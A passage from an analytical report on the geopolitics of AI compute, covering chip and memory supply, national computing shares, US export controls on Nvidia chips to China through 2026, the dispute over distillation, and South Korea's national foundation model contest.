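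South Korea's position in memory is stronger than it appears from the table. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron hold the whole market, which scores 4,174 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If SK Hynix has 57%, that score implies shares of about 22% and 21% for the other two. The two Korean companies together supply nearly four-fifths of a component that leading accelerators need. No Korean language model was nearly as important.

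Huawei's difficulties show how much high-bandwidth memory matters. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026.

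China's own strength is in raw materials, but these give it a different kind of power. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost:

**change in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × change in input price**

If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but losing the supply altogether could stop production. China can therefore do more damage by withholding gallium than by charging more for it, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

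A company's home country is also only a partial guide to who controls its operations. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and separates where a firm is headquartered from where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through factories and other operations on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection is enough to give a government control. Amazon's data centre in Seoul, for example, is subject to Korean law, while Amazon itself is subject to American law.

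### Computing capacity by country

Estimates of national shares differ partly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known large clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Ownership of leading AI chips | End of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |

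The figures in the top row come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. They leave about 18% for all other countries. These figures are probably the best guide to location, because the cluster data have large gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though it considers the distribution by country broadly representative. Epoch AI describes Germany, Japan and France, former leaders in scientific supercomputing, as marginal in those data.

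The American ownership figure covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including the chips in their foreign data centres. Their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together own less computing power than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figures uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

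World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country that doubles its capacity in a year loses about two-fifths of its share of the world total. The global pace is hard for South Korea, Israel or Germany to match, even with large new projects.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

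Cottier, who later joined Epoch AI, has also tried to measure the gap between the United States and China by comparing one site in each country. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examine a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite photographs, counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, and used the units' type and size to estimate how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity gives the power available for computing.

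Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of them were running, based on signs such as moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, assuming four months between sale and installation. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

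Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. On 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* raised the Tennessee site's figure to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which reduces the ratio to 5.5%. Even the top of the range for Horinger would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger is a fair example of China's best data centres, although two sites can't represent two countries. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed it. The smuggling estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 2 alone now has roughly three-quarters as many.

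Chip supply explains more of this gap than money or electricity does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the site so far at $6.4 billion, and China has abundant energy. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents once another building opens in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Most countries have no site on either scale and would have to rent computing power. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins studied where chips can be rented. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer pages of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed 187 "cloud regions" (clusters of linked data centres in one area) and noted which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They also interviewed ten people from cloud companies,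 research and policy.

Only 39 countries and territories had a cloud region at all, and 30 of these offered AI chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort the world by the kind of chip available:

- **Compute North** has chips suited to training large models, in practice the A100 or H100. Seventeen places qualify on this test.
- **Compute South** has only older chips, more useful for running models than for training them. Thirteen places had nothing better than the V100.
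- **Compute Desert** has no AI chips for rent from these companies. Most of the world's countries are in this group.

China had 27 regions with AI chips, the United States had 22, and all other countries together had 52. But the American regions had better hardware. Eight of them offered the H100, the newest chip at the time, while most Chinese regions had V100s. The only other region with the H100 was in the Netherlands.

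South Korea, Israel and Germany are all in the North, and each had a single region that offered A100s. Taiwan is in the South, although its factories make nearly all the world's leading AI chips. Lehdonvirta told TIME that the names are only an analogy, meant to draw attention to global divisions.

American export rules help explain why China had no H100s, but not why most other countries also had older chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach American data centres first because Nvidia is based there. Early demand may also have made the United States the cheapest place to keep expanding.

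The census has serious limits. It counts regions, not chips, so a region with a few A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands. The cloud companies keep their chip counts secret, though the people interviewed generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type. The census also leaves out Google's own chips, private clusters and scientific supercomputers such as the French one that trained BLOOM.

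A country's category doesn't determine what its developers can build. The United Arab Emirates falls in the Desert because none of its three cloud regions had AI chips, yet its researchers had released Falcon-180B a month earlier. The boundary between training chips and older chips also changes over time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, the same chips that put a country in the South three years later.

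### Access without owning chips

An organisation without its own chips can rent them abroad, pay for an API or download open weights. Each option leaves something important in someone else's hands:

| Route | What the user controls | What others control |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips from a foreign cloud company | Training data, software and the finished weights | The machines, the price and whether the rental continues |
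| Using an API | The requests and the use made of the answers | The model, its price and any data sent to it |
| Running open weights on local machines | The model, its further training and the data | The supply of chips and the release of better models |
| Running open weights in a foreign cloud | The choice of model and its further training | The machines and the price |

Renting is the only one of these routes that lets a developer train a large model from scratch, and even the leaders use it. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Anthropic relies on Google and Amazon and also uses Colossus 2, so three of its competitors supply it with computing power. But Anthropic is a very large customer and is under the same government as its suppliers. A Korean or German start-up has less bargaining power and depends on American rules about who may rent advanced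 chips.

An API requires the least money and skill at the start. In 2022, Cottier estimated that producing 150 million English words with GPT-3 through OpenAI's API would cost $4,000. Running BLOOM on rented machines would have cost $240 for the same amount of text, but only after a very able computer science graduate had spent three months setting it up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the price of output at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

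Gomes argues that low prices change the form of dependence without ending it. A government that sends its data to a foreign API no longer needs many chips, but it depends on the foreign company. Participants in a discussion at Duke University similarly said that countries relying on foreign infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access.

Open weights avoid much of this, which is why Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees them as one of the main ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. A ministry can download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs without sending data abroad. The largest models need more powerful hardware. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, too much for eight 80-gigabyte accelerators to hold.

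Countries that want to buy such accelerators have few suppliers to choose from. Huawei was the most obvious alternative to the American companies, but in September Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put its foreign sales plans on hold.

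## What have export controls on chips changed?

American export controls have reduced the number of advanced chips that reach China, but Chinese developers have still trained strong models. They used chips that earlier versions of the rules allowed, stockpiled chips, machines rented abroad and smuggled hardware. The rules have changed direction several times. By December 2026 Nvidia could apply to sell China its H200, a chip about three times as fast as the A100, which the first rule blocked in 2022.

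### The test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In late August 2022 it notified Nvidia and its competitor AMD that they needed licences to sell certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) names China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance as the reasons. It required a licence for any chip that met both of these conditions:

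- **Link speed.** The chip can exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory.
- **Performance.** The chip scores at least 4,800 on this formula:

**score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

BIS would presume that it should refuse most applications, so the licence requirement was close to a ban.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above the limit. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and 624 × 8 gives the same score, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting a different precision. Nvidia also advertises double these speeds for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary, dense speed. The A100's links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit.

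The link condition was meant to cover chips suited to large clusters, but a manufacturer could avoid the rule by slowing only the links. Nvidia did so within weeks. Its A800 was an A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and its H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. The table applies the rules to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
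|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 300 | No | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |

For a year, Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip with more than three times the A100's score. Its slower links made large training runs less efficient, but good software could recover much of the loss.

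### The revision of October 2023

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with a rule that took effect in mid-November. The rule dropped the condition on link speed. Nvidia had designed its products for China around that condition, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, so the rule covered the A800 and H800.

BIS also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each scored below 4,800. It added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04. BIS set lower limits for a second group of data-centre chips, including a score of 2,400 combined with a density of 1.6.

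Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside both groups. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100's. Memory speed matters for running a model because the chip must read the parameters from memory for each new token, which often limits its speed. So although the H20 was weak for training, it was good for running models for customers, which the score did not reflect.

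The revision also applied outside China. BIS's later *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever its data centre is. But a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner.

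### The country tiers of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Close allies.** Eighteen countries and territories, including Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and Canada, could import chips with few limits.
- **Countries under caps.** Most of the world, including Israel and the United Arab Emirates, could import a limited amount.
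- **Countries under an arms embargo.** China, Russia and others remained almost completely cut off.

The standard cap for a country in the middle tier was a combined score of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100 chips. If Israel had used all of them to train one model for 100 days, at 40% of top speed, the run would have reached about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over a third of what xAI used for Grok-3. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies that met American security standards could apply for more. Israel could still have trained a large model under these terms, but its companies would have needed American approval to keep growing.

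Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners. The caps never limited Israel in practice, so they cannot explain AI21's decline or the small number of large Israeli models.

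### H20 and H200 sales

The policy on sales to China changed more often. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 by requiring a licence. Three months later it assured Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same score as the H100 and more memory, and its score is nearly seven times the H20's.

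On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example, scores about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and still faces a presumption of refusal.

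An exporter's sales to China must not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them, and its total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half its shipments of that product for use in the United States. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. The chips therefore pass through American territory, where the government collects a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

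#### Approvals and deliveries

In November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records that the government normally keeps confidential. They show that between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent, counting subsidiaries, and 75,000 for Alibaba. Some of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

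All these chips would have added more than 40% to the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, but few arrived at first. The approved transactions are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American reluctance was not the main cause. Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

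The Chinese government was holding back the imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. In August, Beijing began admitting H200s for ByteDance and Tencent case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

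Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, roughly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

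### The rules in force in December 2026

Two days after Kress spoke, a new rule took effect on rented chips, which the earlier controls largely did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

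"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million across linked data centres, equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, a cluster of that size could repeat GPT-3's training run in 12 days but would need 48 years for Grok-3's. The limit leaves Chinese customers enough foreign capacity to run or adapt models, but far too little to train a leading one.

| Destination or customer | Chips up to the level of the H200 | Faster chips |
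|---|---|---|
| Customers in China | Case-by-case review, with conditions | Presumption of refusal |
| Chinese companies' own data centres abroad | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Foreign data centres that rent more than the limit to Chinese companies | Licence required | Licence required |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required, except for American companies | Licence required, except for American companies |
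| Germany and South Korea, for local use | No licence | No licence |

BIS chose the five named countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be passed on from there. The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and restores earlier licence requirements for a longer list of countries, including the United Arab Emirates. Israel was exempt from those earlier requirements, so its companies should again be able to buy chips on much the same terms as German and Korean ones.

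Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also includes claims about whether past arrangements of this kind were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models.

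*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council instead of BIS staff. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules. This attribution and the reported pressure to approve H200 sales suggest that parts of the administration disagreed about how strict the controls should be.

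### Which models can show an effect?

Almost all the Chinese models of 2020 to 2022, including GLM-130B, came before the controls. Ding and Xiao found that most Chinese teams probably used Nvidia chips, which shows how much Chinese developers had to lose but does not measure the controls' later effect on them. The controls also cannot explain why PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and HyperCLOVA used less compute than GPT-3.

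Huawei is a partial exception, because the United States had restricted it separately since 2019. Under those restrictions, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. TSMC had made Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, the kind used for PanGu-α. The restrictions hurt Huawei's chip business two years before the United States limited what other Chinese developers could buy.

For models trained from 2023 on, the controls matter, but Chinese developers had several ways around them.

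#### DeepSeek and the permitted chips

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case. DeepSeek's technical report describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on 2,048 H800s, the chip that could legally be exported to China until the 2023 revision. The main run took about 54 days. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times as much compute as GPT-3 but less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that V3 matched or beat on many tests.

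DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slow links. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips constantly send tokens to experts that may be in other servers. The engineers limited each token to experts in at most four servers. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data, and scheduled calculation and communication to happen at the same time. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which halves the traffic and doubles the chip's top speed compared with 16-bit numbers.

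DeepSeek's V3 is evidence that a skilled team could train a strong model on a few thousand H800 chips, which the badly designed 2022 rule had let through. Commentators took V3 and its successor, R1, as proof that the controls had failed, but V3 reveals little about what the team could have done if the rule had covered the H800. Its widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the rental value of the chips during the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips.

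#### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Announcing controls in stages gave Chinese companies time to buy. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. BIS restricted the A800 two months later. DeepSeek's parent company had bought its 10,000 A100s even earlier.

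Smuggling probably supplied more. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. On the price assumed above, that is eight times the computing power of the H200s Nvidia sold in China in its last reported quarter. American prosecutors have described cases involving shell companies, false customs papers and relabelled servers, often routed through South-East Asia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled one such investigation.

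Chips rented abroad are harder to count. Technopolis News writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. It does not describe the signs, so the claim needs better evidence. It also quotes an export lawyer, Dan Fisher-Owens, who suggests the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, Chinese developers had access to better chips than the domestic totals imply, and the rule of November 2026 could affect them more than any other since 2022.

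### The case that the controls widened the gap

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, defended the controls in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, shortly after R1 appeared. He argued that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with the industry's usual yearly fall in costs. He also argued that efficiency would not cancel out an advantage in hardware, because American companies could adopt the same methods and run them on far more chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in this conclusion.

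Chinese developers have made similar statements against their own commercial interest. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote far more to research.

By a rough calculation, the controls may have deprived China of chips equivalent to between 600,000 and 1.1 million H100s. In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted destinations had regularly supplied 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia chips make up about 60% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or a little over 10 million. A fifth to a quarter of that would be 2.1 to 2.6 million. China has an estimated two million from all sources, including smuggling and Huawei, and if about a quarter of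 those are domestic, about 1.5 million are foreign.

That is a serious loss for Chinese developers, but it explains only a small part of the difference between the two countries. With another million H100-equivalents, China would still have had about a quarter of the American total, because American companies spent much more on data centres. Chinese companies might also have spent more if they had been able to buy the best chips, so this calculation could understate the effect of the controls.

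The lag of Chinese models, measured in months, shows no upward trend as the export controls tightened, so it is not evidence that the controls widened the gap in models as well as chips. Stockpiles and smuggling may have delayed the effect. The controls may also have kept the lag from shrinking, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### The case that the controls sped up Chinese substitution

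Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the best-known opponent of the controls until he resigned in November 2026. He argued that Chinese developers would write their software for Nvidia's chips as long as they could buy them. If they could not, he said, they would help Huawei improve its own chips, and Huawei would eventually compete worldwide. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Nvidia stood to earn tens of billions of dollars from this market, but Huang's argument can be judged separately from his motives.

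According to James, domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. Huawei can sell all the AI chips it makes, and has postponed foreign sales because demand at home is so high. Its customers now include some of the strongest Chinese developers. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek's published code makes it easier for others to switch to Ascend chips.

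Running a model on Ascend chips is easier than training one on them, because fewer chips have to work together and a fault interrupts one answer instead of a run lasting months. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. Huawei has trained large models, including Pangu Ultra, on its own hardware. But the live traffic that DeepSeek reports does not show that it can train its best models without Nvidia.

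Huawei's chips are also slower. The specifications it announced for the Ascend 950 in September 2025 give a score of 8,000 under the American formula, about half that of the H200. The larger problem is how few Huawei can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If they were all 910Cs, they would equal about 150,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the smuggling estimate.

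Somala and Bye expect Nvidia to produce 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. If Chinese companies could still buy a fifth of Nvidia's output, the low end of their earlier share, they would receive five times as much computing power as Huawei is expected to produce that year. So far, Chinese chips replace only a small part of the computing power that the controls keep out.

The controls both help and hinder Huawei. Restrictions on finished chips give it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Restrictions on manufacturing equipment, which BIS introduced in the same rule of October 2022, make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to produce advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Huawei had relied on imported memory until then. TSMC had also made many of the processors in Huawei's recent Ascend chips, producing them for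 an intermediary until late 2024. Without the limits on equipment and memory, the growth in demand might have helped Huawei much more.

#### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

Huang's argument requires evidence that China would have replaced foreign chips with its own more slowly without the controls. China had aimed for self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019. Peng Cheng Lab was already buying Ascend chips in 2020, when it could still order from Nvidia.

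Commercial demand for Chinese chips, however, came mostly after the controls. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had little reason to accept slower chips and less mature software while they could buy A100s. The risk of losing access gave them a reason, and every later policy reversal in Washington strengthened it. The controls therefore probably sped up the adoption of Chinese chips.

Lifting the export controls would not necessarily slow the growth of China's chip industry. In 2026 the United States offered H200 chips and Beijing turned most of them away, accepting a shortage to protect its own industry. This is a problem for Huang's position, because more permissive American rules did not win back the market. It also weakens the claim that American controls alone explain how little computing power China has, since for part of 2026 Chinese import policy kept out chips that the United States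 had approved.

### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls do not stop a developer from learning from a rival's finished model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems or examples of how to complete a programming task. The developer still needs chips for its own training, but it avoids much of the labour and computation that went into finding good answers.

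On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build competing models. The complaint is therefore mainly about breach of contract and hidden access to the models.

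Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

The second account fits the technical record better. DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently on H800s because of the model's design and the way the engineers divided the work, not because of distillation. Distillation also doesn't supply most of the text in a training run of many trillions of tokens. But it could explain a good part of the models' skill at reasoning and programming, which developers add in later stages of training with much less data.

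The steady lag does not show whether Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation. A company that copies answers from a new American model has to wait for its release, so heavy distillation would keep Chinese models a few months behind, but ordinary imitation of published methods would cause a similar delay. A better test would come if American companies succeed in blocking distillation. If Washington is right, the lag should then grow even if China's supply of chips stays the same.

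## What can a smaller country's AI strategy achieve?

A smaller country can get a useful model in its own languages and some computing power at home for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Matching the leading developers costs billions, and no smaller country has done it. South Korea has tried hardest. Its first attempt was still under way in December 2026 when its parliament approved money for a second, much larger one.

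### Four aims behind "sovereign AI"

Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean national control of models, computing power or both. The phrase covers at least four aims, and a programme can achieve one and fail at another.

| Aim | Test of success | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A model in the national language | It handles the language better or more cheaply than foreign models do | Ability outside that language, and the supply of chips |
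| Domestic computing power | Local researchers and companies can get chips when they need them | The chips come from abroad |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | Services keep running and improving if a foreign company or government cuts the country off | Quality, if domestic products are worse |
| A place at the frontier | The country's best model is about as capable as the world's best | The cost, which rises every year |

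The aims can conflict. A government that buys ten thousand Nvidia chips gains computing power and moves closer to the frontier, but becomes more dependent on Nvidia and American export policy. A government that adapts Alibaba's open weights may get a better model than it could train itself, but then relies on a Chinese company for the next version.

### South Korea's national model project

South Korea launched its national foundation model project in June 2025 as a contest between companies. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government also required the teams to train their own models instead of adapting foreign ones.

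The government started with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a video game company. It planned to eliminate some teams at each evaluation and lent chips to those that remained.

Naver was eliminated in January 2026 because the image-processing component it had taken from Alibaba broke the independence rule, although Naver's total score was among the top four. NC AI was eliminated because of its score. Naver chose not to apply for the vacant place, which went to Motif Technologies, a small start-up.

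The rule that excluded Naver covered only the origin of a model's parameters. All the teams could train on Nvidia chips, which the government supplied. In the first half of 2026, each team had about 768 B200 chips.

#### The August 2026 result

The second evaluation gave 40 points for benchmarks (standardised tests), 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' ratings. On 18 August the science ministry announced that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG would advance and Motif would not. It published every team's scores nine days later, at Motif's request. Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026), in *Science ministry publishes detailed scores*, give them as follows:

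| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The users' ratings seem to have decided the result, although Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that no single category had. Without those ratings, Motif would have had 51.7 points, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have come last with 50.1. With LG's user score, Motif would have tied for first place.

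AI professionals awarded 15 of the 25 user points, and a panel of 185 members of the public awarded the other ten. *GPU support worth 120 billion won for three "national AI" teams* (Ahn, 2026) includes Ryu's statement that the public's votes did not change the outcome. A complaint about tuning models to the tests did not affect the outcome either. The testing company Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation.

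Whether the ministry chose well depends on which aim matters most. It dropped Motif, the team that had come closest to the leaders, which counts against the decision if catching up was the main aim. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Motif's model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and ranked tenth in the world, the best result from any country except the United States and China.

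If the aim was a model that Korean companies and public bodies would use, the other three were stronger candidates. SK Telecom had already put its models into large commercial services. Upstage was building its model into the web portal Daum. It was also working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, which makes its project the most relevant to hardware independence.

Some experts thought the benchmarks counted for too much. *How should the third evaluation work?* (Seo, 2026) quotes Choi Byung-ho of Korea University, who argues that a sovereign model has to suit the country's factories, language, culture and security needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that giving a foreign index more than 20% to 30% of the marks would direct the national budget toward scoring well on a foreign leaderboard. The index carried 25 of the 100 points, which is already within that range.

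The user ratings reflected the interface and tools around a model as well as the model itself, so a small research company can lose points for an unpolished product. Seo's experts recommended measurable criteria instead, such as response time, running cost and results in workplace trials.

#### How far from 95%?

The published scores allow a rough check on the 95% target. SK Telecom had 22.2 benchmark points, of which 13.4 came from tests run by a Korean government agency. The other 8.8, out of a possible 25, came from Artificial Analysis's index. If the ministry converted scores in proportion, that is about 35 on the index's own scale. The same conversion turns Motif's 11.9 points into just under 48, close to its reported 47. Motif ranked tenth, so the leader must have scored at least 47, and SK Telecom's model therefore reached at most about three-quarters of the leader's score.

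A target set as a percentage of the leader's score also rises whenever the leader improves. If the best model scores 80 on a test, a 95% target is 76, but when the best model reaches 90, the target becomes 85.5. To keep meeting it, a team with a fixed number of chips has to improve as fast as companies that add chips every month.

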